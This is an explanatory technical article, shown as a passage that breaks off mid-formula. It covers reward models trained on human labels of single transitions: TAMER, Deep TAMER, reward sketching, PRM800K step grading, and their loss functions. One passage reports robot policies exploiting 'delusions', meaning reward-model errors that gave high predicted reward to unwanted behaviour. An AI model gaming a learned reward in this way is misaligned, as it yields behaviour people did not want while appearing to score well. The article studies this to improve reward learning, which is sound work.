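# Training reward models on human labels of single transitions, and how they go wrong

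## Reward models trained on labelled transitions

A reward model is a function, in current practice a neural network, that takes one step of an agent's behaviour and predicts the reward a person would assign to it. It can be trained with ordinary supervised learning. People label individual steps with a word such as "good" or "unsafe", or with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels. The agent then trains against the predictions, which take little compute, so nobody has to watch every step. Researchers have used the method on Tetris, on a car-racing game, and more recently on language models whose written reasoning people grade step by step.

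### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards. The agent starts in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a *transition*. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition, and a *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually written as a probability for each action in each state. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives these textbook definitions. The formal name for this setup is a Markov decision process.

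In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues placed an agent in a square room with sides of length 1, with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The state is the agent's position. The action is a velocity of at most 0.01 per step, so crossing from wall to wall takes at least a hundred steps. A person labels a transition *good* if it ends inside the goal, *unsafe* if it ends inside the trap and *neutral* if it ends anywhere else. These labels are worth +1, −10 and 0. In the published experiments, which tested an algorithm called ReQueST, the labels came from a program that knew where the two regions were, rather than from a person. Because the regions are known, anyone can check a learned model against the *true reward*, the one the person wants maximised. This check is rarely possible outside such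 toy settings.

The reward model for the room is a classifier that takes a transition and outputs a probability for each label. The predicted reward is the average of the three labels' values, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.3 for good, 0.1 for unsafe and 0.6 for neutral, the predicted reward is 0.3 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.7, so a 10% chance of the trap outweighs a 30% chance of the goal.

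What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), often with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. As Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, an agent with $\gamma$ near 0 values only the immediate reward, and one with $\gamma$ near 1 values all future rewards almost equally. A reward a hundred steps ahead keeps 37% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only about 0.003% when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the room, an agent that starts at the far wall with $\gamma$ at 0.9 therefore has almost nothing to gain from walking to the goal.

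### Recognising a reward and programming one

Anyone who knows the coordinates of the goal and the trap can program the reward for the room in a line or two. Most tasks that people care about are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in those terms. A simple stand-in formula will often produce behaviour that scores well without scrambling the egg, but most people can tell whether an egg is scrambled by looking at it.

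Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this observation into an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They gave yes-or-no questions as a counterexample, since judging the answer may be no easier than finding it, but they expected evaluation to be easier again if the user also asked for an explanation. Judging can also demand less skill than demonstrating. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of simulated helicopter flight, where only an expert can work the controls but other people may be able to judge the flying.

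Labelling single steps requires somewhat more than this. A person needs no foresight to see that the agent is in the trap, but needs a lot of it to decide whether a chess move was good. Reddy and colleagues concede that a person may be unable to evaluate an agent at all when it manages a public transit system or a sequence of drug treatments.

### Likelihood, and how a network finds it

The usual measure of how well a model fits the labels is *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Suppose a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The probability of that particular sequence is $p^7(1-p)^3$, which is about 0.00098 for a fair coin ($p = 0.5$), 0.0022 for $p = 0.7$ and 0.00048 for $p = 0.9$. The likelihood is highest at $p = 0.7$, so 0.7 is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate.

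A reward model is also fitted by maximum likelihood, but the probability it estimates varies from transition to transition. Training searches for the network weights that make the human labels as probable as possible. This approach can go wrong when some outcomes are missing from the data. If a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that it always lands heads. If a person has never labelled a transition in the trap, the model has no examples of "unsafe" and can similarly learn that every transition is safe.

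For the coin, school calculus finds the best $p$. A network has too many weights for that (those in the room experiment had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which makes more than a thousand weights), so practitioners use *gradient descent*. They take the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product into a sum and a maximum into a minimum, and then lower it in small steps. For the coin, a search that starts at $p = 0.5$ finds a slope of −8 there, and subtracting 0.01 times the slope moves $p$ to 0.58. The next two steps lead to 0.63 and 0.66, shrinking as the slope approaches zero near 0.7. For a network, the algorithm computes the slope for every weight and adjusts them all at once, typically using a small random batch of labels for each step.

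### A step of reasoning as a transition

A language model that writes out a solution is also an agent taking steps. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, the action is the next step, and the next state is the same text with that step appended. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), the label is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The paper defines a *process reward model* as a network that predicts this label from the text up to and including the step.

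Suppose the problem is $3(x+2) = 21$ and the model writes "$3x + 6 = 21$", then "$3x = 27$", then "$x = 9$". A grader marks the first line correct and the second incorrect, since 21 minus 6 is 15. The last line is hard to label because 27 divided by 3 is 9, but 9 does not solve the problem. Because correctness becomes ambiguous after a mistake, Gadetsky and colleagues record only the position of the first wrong step, and their training objective leaves out everything after it. They also warn that some researchers use "process reward model" for a network that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Such a network can give a correct step a low score if the model is likely to make a mistake later.

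Unlike the agent in the room, whose next state depends on some physics, a reasoning agent produces its next state by writing it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that the text is fully readable but lacks a verdict on each step, which may require human experts or formal verification. The paper calls training with such verdicts *process supervision* and training on final results alone *outcome supervision*. Outcome supervision is much cheaper, but a solution can contain a mistake in the middle and still reach the right answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists the ability to catch such cases among the advantages of step-wise rewards.

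### Comparing two behaviours instead

The main alternative to labelling single transitions is to show a person two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues used pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They assumed that the odds of a person preferring one clip grow exponentially with the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. A comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip decided the person's choice. It also doesn't fix the zero point of the reward, since adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no preference between clips of equal length. Labelling a single transition "neutral", with a fixed value of 0, solves both problems but requires an absolute judgement. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also found, on simulated robots,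 that comparing single frames would have taken significantly more answers than comparing clips to reach the same result. It is doubtful how far this counts against labels like good, unsafe and neutral, because numerical scores require a person to keep a scale steady over hundreds of judgements, and someone who only has to spot the trap doesn't need a scale.

### From TAMER to process reward models

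This line of work goes back to TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008) first tested on Tetris. In the 2009 version, a person watched the agent and pressed one key for approval or another for disapproval. A linear model, fitted by gradient descent, predicted this signal from features of the state and action, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but showed no learning in their first 500 games.

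Labels in TAMER mean something different from labels in most later work. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer weighs an action's long-run effects before pressing the key, so their agent chooses the action with the best predicted label instead of maximising a return. They warned that the human signal is therefore not an exact replacement for a reward function. In the room, a TAMER trainer would approve a step towards the goal, whereas a trainer using the three-label scheme would label it neutral, leaving the agent to work out that a run of neutral steps leads to good ones.

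Researchers began using deep networks for reward models in 2017. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, replaced the linear model with one that works from screen images. Christiano and colleagues trained deep reward networks on comparisons, asking for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described the general method as *reward modelling*, in which a system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback and how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The room experiment followed in 2019.

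Work on language models then applied step labels to written reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), whose graded solutions became the PRM800K dataset, reported that process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of data tested. In that comparison, a larger reward model supplied the step labels instead of people. This isolated the effect of the type of supervision, but it means the result supports step labels in general and human labels only indirectly.

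Process reward models now have several uses. Gadetsky and colleagues test theirs at locating the first error in a solution, choosing among many candidate answers, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such models as central to test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when answering a question, and includes agent trajectories alongside reasoning. Agents are harder to judge because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes, the correctness of an individual action is not clear-cut, unlike in mathematics, and researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Human labels have become the bottleneck. Both Gadetsky and colleagues and *Inducing Process Supervision* point to the cost of these labels and propose ways to train models that judge each step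 without them.

When a person does supply the labels, the learned reward can be wrong for three reasons. Some labels are wrong because the person misjudged the transition or pressed the wrong key. Others are careful and honest, but the model is built on a wrong assumption about what they mean. For example, a trainer may demand more for the same approval as the agent improves, a drift that Knox and Stone thought likely but had not tested. The agent can also reach transitions unlike any that people labelled. In the room, models trained on the transitions the agent met when it started from the lower left corner missed the trap and wrongly predicted that continuing up and to the right past the goal was good.

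## Collecting the labels

People can label transitions by sorting them one at a time into categories, pressing keys while the agent acts, drawing a curve of the reward over a recorded episode, or marking the steps of a written solution as correct or incorrect. The format affects which errors occur and how many labels a person produces in an hour, which can range from about a hundred to tens of thousands.

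Sorting transitions into categories is the least demanding way to label them. For example, a person can look at one transition, without time pressure, and label it good, neutral or unsafe. The researchers have to choose the value of each label beforehand, and the labels can't show that one good transition is better than another. More categories would capture such differences, but they also require finer judgement. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of categories on two simulated walking robots, using ratings of short segments of behaviour instead of single transitions. A program that knew the true reward supplied the ratings. On one robot, more categories gave better results, and five or six outperformed pairwise comparisons. On the other, two or three categories outperformed comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. White and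 colleagues suspected that the program had drawn the boundaries between categories in the wrong places. People may also apply the boundaries inconsistently, which a program doesn't.

### Pressing a key while the agent acts

Real-time feedback needs no video player and no pausing. The person watches the agent and reacts, as trainers did in TAMER. But the reaction comes late, and nothing in a key press identifies the transition that prompted it. Deep TAMER, the version of TAMER that learns from screen images, handles the delay by spreading each signal over the recent past. Warnell and colleagues fitted the reward model $\hat H$ by minimising a weighted squared error,

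$$\ell = w(t^s, t^e, t^f)\,\bigl[\hat H(s,a) - h\bigr]^2,$$

where $h$ is the person's signal, given at time $t^f$, and the agent was in state $s$ from time $t^s$ to time $t^e$ before taking action $a$. The weight $w$ is the probability that the signal refers to that state and action:

$$w = \int_{d_1}^{d_2} f_{\text{delay}}(u)\,du, \qquad d_1 = t^f - t^e, \quad d_2 = t^f - t^s.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the shortest and the longest delay with which the person could have been reacting to that state.

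The function $f_{\text{delay}}$ is an assumed probability distribution for the person's delay. Warnell and colleagues treated every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely, so the density is 1/3.8, or about 0.26 per second, inside that range and zero outside it. A later passage of their paper gives the lower limit as 0.28.

Suppose a trainer watches the Atari game *Bowling*, which ran at about 20 frames per second in the experiment, and presses the approval key at 12.00 seconds. The agent released the ball in the frame from 9.00 to 9.05 seconds, so the delay is between 2.95 and 3.00 seconds and the weight is 0.05/3.8, or 0.013. A frame from 11.90 to 11.95 seconds gets zero weight because it is too recent for anyone to have reacted to it, and a frame at 7.50 seconds gets zero because it is too old. All 76 frames between 8.00 and 11.80 seconds, including the release, get the same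 0.013. The network can therefore learn that the release mattered only by training on many presses, in which good releases keep coming before approval while the frames around them vary.

A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 feedback signals. Warnell and colleagues stored and reused them, updating the network every 10 frames although a new signal came only about every 25. They had already trained the image-processing part of the network on frames from random play, without human input. This part compressed two screen images into 100 numbers, so the feedback only had to train a small network on top.

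Nine people trained agents this way after playing two games themselves and practising for ten minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER, which uses a linear model, learned nothing useful from the same screen images in the same time. Two standard algorithms that learn from the game score also learned nothing useful in that time, and they fail at *Bowling* even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the score changes so rarely. *Bowling* suits human feedback unusually well because people find it easy to judge and hard to play, and Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

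The agents did worse with eight further trainers, whose feedback delay was assumed to follow the distribution from the original TAMER work, a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If these are its shape and scale, the average delay is 0.56 seconds and delays over 2 seconds have a probability below 1%. The trainers had tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so the short-delay assumption put almost all the weight on frames in which the ball was already rolling. The right delay therefore depends on the game and on what people wait to see, and a setting that works for one task may credit the wrong transitions in another.

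People also tire of pressing keys. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little later. Most of the labels therefore describe the agent's clumsy early behaviour rather than the more skilled behaviour that comes afterwards. In one earlier study the paper describes, researchers made the agent behave worse whenever feedback slowed down, which drew more feedback but hurt the agent's performance. Li and colleagues looked for a signal that requires no effort from the trainer, and filmed the faces of 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, as they trained an agent to play a Mario game. In simulation, an agent could learn from feedback predicted from the faces alone, but during the sessions the agent learned only from key presses, because the software could not read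 expressions reliably enough in real time.

*GUIDE* (2024) replaced the discrete signals with a continuous value that the trainer adjusts while watching, which gives a much denser stream of labels. But values given at different times in a session are hard to compare. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recordings of 50 people giving this kind of feedback in three games, each person spending 5 minutes on one game and 10 minutes on each of the other two. When they plotted similar stretches of behaviour close together, the feedback on neighbouring points varied widely, most clearly in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to reach the goal. The plots fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if people had been inattentive.

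### Drawing the reward as a curve

With recorded behaviour there is no delay to correct. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to label videos of a robot arm lifting blocks, stacking them and picking up cloth. The annotator moves a cursor along the timeline of an episode, usually 20 seconds (200 time steps) long, while the screen shows the frame at that point. This draws a curve between 0 and 1 for how far the robot has got with the task. Frames in which the task is complete go in a green band at the top of the chart. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute with this method, which Cabi and colleagues call *reward sketching*. They collected 1,201 sketches, or up to 240,000 labelled frames, for stacking a green block on a red one.

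Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but often not about the overall height of the curve. Suppose one person draws the reach, the grasp and the lift at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and another draws them at 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8. A model trained by regression, which tries to match the drawn values, would have to explain a difference that comes from the annotators and has nothing to do with the robot. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained on order. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ of the same episode, with drawn values $s$ and predicted rewards $r$, the ranking loss is

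$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\} \quad \text{if } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2,$$

and zero otherwise. If the annotator drew $x_q$ more than 0.2 above $x_t$, the model has to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher for it. The two annotators above impose exactly the same three constraints. If the model predicts 0.45 for the grasp and 0.50 for the lift, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.05.

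Ranking within episodes can't tell a successful episode from a failed one, since each has a best frame. A second loss supplies this information with a threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85 \\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85 \end{cases}$$

Frames drawn above 0.85 count as successes and should get a predicted reward of at least 0.9, while all others should get at most 0.7. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$, so the success term adds 1.0 for a successful frame with a predicted reward of 0.8. The loss uses the curve's absolute values only to judge whether the task is done, and otherwise uses only the order of the frames.

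Policies trained on the first reward models often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high predicted rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted. When this happened, an annotator sketched some of the episodes that showed the problem, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They typically went through this cycle two or three times per task, until the predictions looked satisfactory. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. Each round also added robot data to learn from, so better rewards don't explain all of that progress.

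The final policies lifted a block in 8 of 10 trials under normal conditions and stacked one in 6 of 10. Cabi and colleagues also had a robot learn to insert a USB key while a person corrected the reward model. With 100 sketched demonstrations to start and about 65 sketches added during training, the robot's success rate passed 80% within 8 hours. They point out that sketching works only where people can reliably say which of two moments is better. It is a poor fit for walking, because walking is a cycle, and for tasks in which speed matters.

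### Marking the steps of a solution

Written reasoning takes much longer to label, because the person has to check every step. For PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on a language model's solutions to problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. Graders labeled each step +1, 0 or −1, which their instructions called Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate at that point and reasonably insightful. An Okay step is correct but contributes little, such as a restatement of the problem. A step is Bad if it is wrong, off-topic or too poorly explained to check, or if it leads straight into a dead end.

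In the first phase of the project, graders frequently rated several alternative next steps, and could write their own if all of them were bad. In the second, they received complete solutions and stopped at the first error. In one published example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution has 16 steps and ends in the wrong answer, 320,000 instead of 40,000. The grader gave the first two steps 0, because they only described what to do, and the third −1, because it factorised 200,000 incorrectly. The grader then rated four alternatives to the third step and left the other 13 steps unlabelled. The work took 4 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 40 seconds per rating.

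Grading at that pace is expensive, so it matters which solutions people see. In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues worked in rounds and used the best reward model so far to choose the solutions for the next round. They screened graders with 30 questions at the start. In every round, they gave all graders some of the same solutions and checked the results against their own trusted labels. Graders could flag a step they didn't know how to label, report a broken problem or give up on one that took too long.

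The reward model trained on these labels picked one solution per problem from up to 1,860 candidates, and its choice was correct for 78% of 500 held-out problems. It only selected among finished solutions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained against its scores.

Later datasets changed how steps after an error are labelled. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels them all incorrect. It adopts an earlier definition of a significant error as a step that is wrong, or that makes the correct answer unreachable unless someone revises it. This gives every step a label, but a valid calculation based on a wrong number counts as an error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) uses language models to label each later step individually and trained people to check the labels. The checkers saw each label with the model's explanation, so their checks measure whether people accept the model's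 label. They might have labelled some steps differently without seeing it first.

More recent projects also ask several people about the same solution. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set for finding the earliest error, had annotators with doctoral-level mathematics label each solution until enough of them agreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions because five annotators had not reached agreement. *LSR-Ben* (2026) used three annotators, who also recorded the type and cause of each error. Annotators who disagreed then saw each other's reasons, but about 15% of the material was still discarded. Because the annotators in both projects were trained specialists, these figures suggest that the location of the first error is often a matter of opinion. Discarding the disputed cases makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than the work the reward model will do.

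The cost of human labelling is pushing people towards checking labels instead of producing them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes automatic methods that estimate a step's correctness from how often continuations reach the right answer. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two language models from different families label each step, and their agreement determines what kind of human review an example gets. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model that searches for documents before answering, reports that human labels for 50 of its solutions matched the labelling model's on 84% of steps. Agreement with a stronger model depended heavily on the type of step. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information", which the paper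 concedes is subjective. Human step labels are still worth having for fine-grained work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the best result on ProcessBench came from a model with large-scale step supervision, while a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very poorly.

### Absolute labels and comparisons

In all these formats, the labeller judges one thing at a time. People are more consistent when they compare two behaviours instead, as Christiano and colleagues found with video clips. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) agrees, but adds that each comparison carries little information, so a model can more easily attribute the reward to the wrong feature of the behaviour. A comparison without ties gives at most one bit, while a choice among five ratings can give up to 2.3 bits.

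Ratings can also be faster to collect than comparisons. In a study with 20 participants, White and colleagues recorded about 14 ratings of single segments per minute, against 8.7 comparisons. Part of the difference in speed is presumably that a comparison requires watching two segments. Participants also found rating less demanding and less frustrating.

| Format | What the person does | Reported pace | What the label leaves open |
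|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a segment | Picks a category | About 14 per minute | Differences within a category |
| Real-time key press | Reacts while watching | Around 1,000 in 15 minutes | Which transition it refers to |
| Reward sketch | Draws progress over a video | Hundreds of frames per minute | A common scale across annotators |
| Step mark in PRM800K | Checks a line of reasoning | 7 in under 5 minutes (one example) | Steps after the first error |
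| Comparison | Picks the better of two segments | 8.7 per minute | The zero point of the reward |

Neighbouring frames in a sketch are nearly identical, so labels for two hundred of them provide far less information than two hundred separate judgements. The labelling speeds in the table are therefore not a ranking of the methods.

How the interface presents the behaviour also matters. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten experts 21 minutes with a standard pairwise tool and 21 minutes with one that let them explore and compare groups of behaviours. The group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise tool, and to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. Both tools collected comparisons, so when a study finds comparisons better or worse than ratings, the difference may be partly due to the interface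 it used.

A person's standard for scoring can shift over time, so Ji and Chen converted the continuous values people had given in real time into comparisons between moments in the same 5-second window. Ten values in a window make 45 pairs. They counted a pair as a tie if its values differed by less than 5% of the full range. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these pairs produced better agents than models fitted to the raw values. When trainers were less reliable, Ji and Chen also had to combine the reward models of many people to keep performance high.

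This is strong evidence against taking the size of a rating literally, but it doesn't show that people should stop giving ratings. Cabi and colleagues also collected absolute values and kept mostly their order. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar true returns, but the resulting policies were only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. Researchers can turn absolute labels into comparisons afterwards, as long as they record who gave each label and when. They can't turn comparisons into absolute labels, because comparisons don't record whether both options were bad. Absolute labels therefore seem better for things people can see, such as whether one block is on top of another, but comparisons are probably safer for qualities like smoothness or style, which have no obvious threshold.

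### What the instructions have to settle

Many disagreements between annotators come from questions that nobody settled before labelling began. One is what counts as a step. Language models divide their solutions into steps of very uneven size, so ProcessBench reformatted the solutions to a common step size before labelling. Another is whether to judge a step by itself or by its results. The bowling trainers judged results, because they waited to see what happened to the pins. PRM800K let graders mark a step Great even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as a smart person might reasonably have tried it.

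Some steps are correct but useless. The PRM800K instructions discuss an attempt to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$ by listing $2^1$, $2^2$, $2^3$ and so on. The first few lines are Great because they reveal a pattern. Somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, further lines stop making progress, and graders should switch to Okay at a point they choose themselves. A reward model that saw each line without the earlier ones could not learn this rule, so whoever writes the instructions also has to decide how much context the annotator and the model will share.

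The same instructions give graders about 30 seconds to verify a step. If they need pencil and paper, they mark the step Bad even if it is true. *VersaPRM* (2025) has nearly the same rule. The rule saves time and favours clear writing, but the label then mixes correctness with readability, and a model trained on it will give low scores to some true statements. Anyone who wants to measure correctness alone has to collect separate labels for the two.

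Instructions should also say how serious an error has to be. Annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, had trouble agreeing on which answers were correct. Agreement improved when they were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Annotators also need an option for cases they can't decide. PRM800K let graders choose "Unsure" sparingly, and the researchers planned to review those cases and update the instructions. Without such an option, people have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from considered judgements in the training data.

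## From labels to a loss function

Every loss function for a reward model rests on an assumption about how people produce labels. The designer writes the probability that a person gives a transition a particular label as a function of the network's output, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss for that label. If the person judges each transition separately, the total loss is the sum of these losses over all the labels.

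### Categories

Suppose that a person who sees a transition picks category $c$ with some probability, and might pick another category on another day. The pseudocode for ReQueST, the algorithm that Reddy and colleagues tested in the room with the trap, makes this assumption explicit by drawing every label from a distribution $p_{\text{user}}(c \mid s,a,s')$. The network has to imitate that distribution. It computes a raw score $z_c$ for each category, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

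$$p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s') = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For $N$ labelled transitions, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(c_i \mid s_i,a_i,s'_i),$$

which is the *cross-entropy loss*. Only the probability of the category that the person chose appears in it. If the network gives 0.20 to good, 0.05 to unsafe and 0.75 to neutral, the label "neutral" costs 0.29 (with natural logarithms), "good" costs 1.61 and "unsafe" costs 3.00.

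A language model can serve as the classifier with very little change. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the model predicts the grader's label as a single token after each step of a solution. Training maximises the log-likelihood of that token, as in ordinary language-model training.

Cross-entropy ignores any order among the categories. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. Suppose a person gives a 4, and two models both assign that rating a probability of 0.3. If one model puts the remaining 0.7 on 3 and the other puts it on 1, both have a loss of 1.20.

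A different assumption about the labeller can repair this without giving up cross-entropy. In the rating-based method of White and colleagues, the network predicts one number for a segment of behaviour, its return $R$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Boundaries $B_0 < B_1 < \dots$ divide that range into categories, and the probability of category $i$ is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

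The product in the exponent is negative only when $R$ lies between a category's two boundaries, so the category that contains $R$ gets the highest probability. Take three categories with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and $k = 30$, the value Wu and colleagues used. A predicted return of 0.7 gives the top category a probability of 0.66, the middle one 0.34 and the bottom one about 0.0002. The loss is then 1.08 if the label is "middle" and 8.4 if it is "bottom". This loss does depend on the order of the ratings, so the objection barely applies to this method, though it does apply to a classifier that scores each category independently.

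### Numbers

For a numerical label $h$, the usual assumption is that the person reports the reward plus an error, and that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative log-likelihood of one label is then

$$-\log p(h \mid s,a,s') = \frac{\bigl(h - r_\theta(s,a,s')\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every label, the last two terms are constants and the first is the squared error times a fixed factor, so maximizing the likelihood gives the same network as minimizing the squared error. A ranking loss is safer for reward sketches, because their heights vary between annotators.

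When some labels are more reliable than others, each gets its own $\sigma_i$, and the factor $1/(2\sigma_i^2)$ becomes a weight. Statisticians call $1/\sigma^2$ the *precision* of a measurement. Suppose a careful annotator with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a transition 0.8, and a hasty one with $\sigma = 0.2$ gives it 0.4. The precisions are 100 and 25, so the best prediction is (100 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.4)/125 = 0.72. With equal weights it would be 0.6. The designer needs to estimate the two standard deviations, for example by having both annotators label the same transitions several times.

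Wu and colleagues learn the weights during training, but for whole loss terms instead of single labels. They score each rating with both a cross-entropy term and a squared-error term, multiply each term by $1/(2\lambda^2)$ and add $\log\lambda$, with a separate $\lambda$ for each. Without the added logarithm, training could shrink the total loss just by increasing $\lambda$. For a term with average loss $E$, the best value is $\lambda^2 = E$, so an average loss of 0.04 gives a weight of 12.5 and an average loss of 1 gives 0.5. On six simulated control tasks, the learned weights mostly did better than equal ones. The ratings came from a program that applied fixed boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show how human inconsistency would affect the weights.

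Each weight in Deep TAMER is the probability that a key press refers to a given frame. These weights can also be read as precisions, so the weight of 0.013 from the bowling example would mean an error variance 76 times that of a press that certainly refers to the frame. This reading is odd, though, because a press meant for another frame isn't a noisy label for this one.

A better derivation assumes that each press refers to exactly one recent frame, which is frame $i$ with probability $w_i$. Averaging the Gaussian negative log-likelihood over the possible frames gives the weighted sum of squared errors that Deep TAMER minimises, up to constants. This is still not quite maximum likelihood, because the exact likelihood averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Under the exact likelihood, a good match on one frame can make up for poor matches on the others, whereas Deep TAMER's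 loss pulls the prediction for every frame in the window towards the signal.

The original TAMER made another assumption, comparing the signal with the weighted sum of the predictions over the whole window. Suppose two frames have weights of 0.5 each and the signal is 1. Predictions of 2 and 0 fit perfectly in TAMER because their weighted sum is 1. In Deep TAMER they have a loss of 1, and only predictions of 1 and 1 fit perfectly. Warnell and colleagues expected their version to be closer to what trainers mean. They also replaced TAMER's linear model and reused old feedback, so their bowling results can't show which loss is better.

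Some labels, such as the three marks in PRM800K (+1, 0 and −1), can be treated either as categories or as points on a scale. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained a regression model on the original marks and compared it with a two-way classifier that the ProcessBench team had trained from the same base model, counting neutral steps as positive. On ProcessBench, the regression model had an average F1 score of 60.6 and the classifier 56.5, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and the accuracy on solutions that don't.

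Pisano and Navigli credit the regression loss for the improvement, but the treatment of neutral steps also changed. A simpler explanation is that the regression model may just be a stricter grader. On the hardest problems, it found the first error in 49.7% of flawed solutions, up from 29.8%, but cleared only 57.3% of correct solutions, down from 86.1%. Stricter grading could raise the harmonic mean of these accuracies, which is higher for a given average when the two are closer together.

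### The position of the first error

Most process reward models treat each step as a separate classification with cross-entropy loss, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). A grader who stops at the first mistake supplies a single fact about the whole solution, namely where that mistake is. The likelihood of this fact follows from the chain rule of probability. Let $p_t$ be the network's probability that step $t$ is correct, given that all the steps before it are. For the first error to fall at step $j$, the earlier steps must all be correct and step $j$ must be wrong:

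$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - p_j)\prod_{t<j} p_t, \qquad P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

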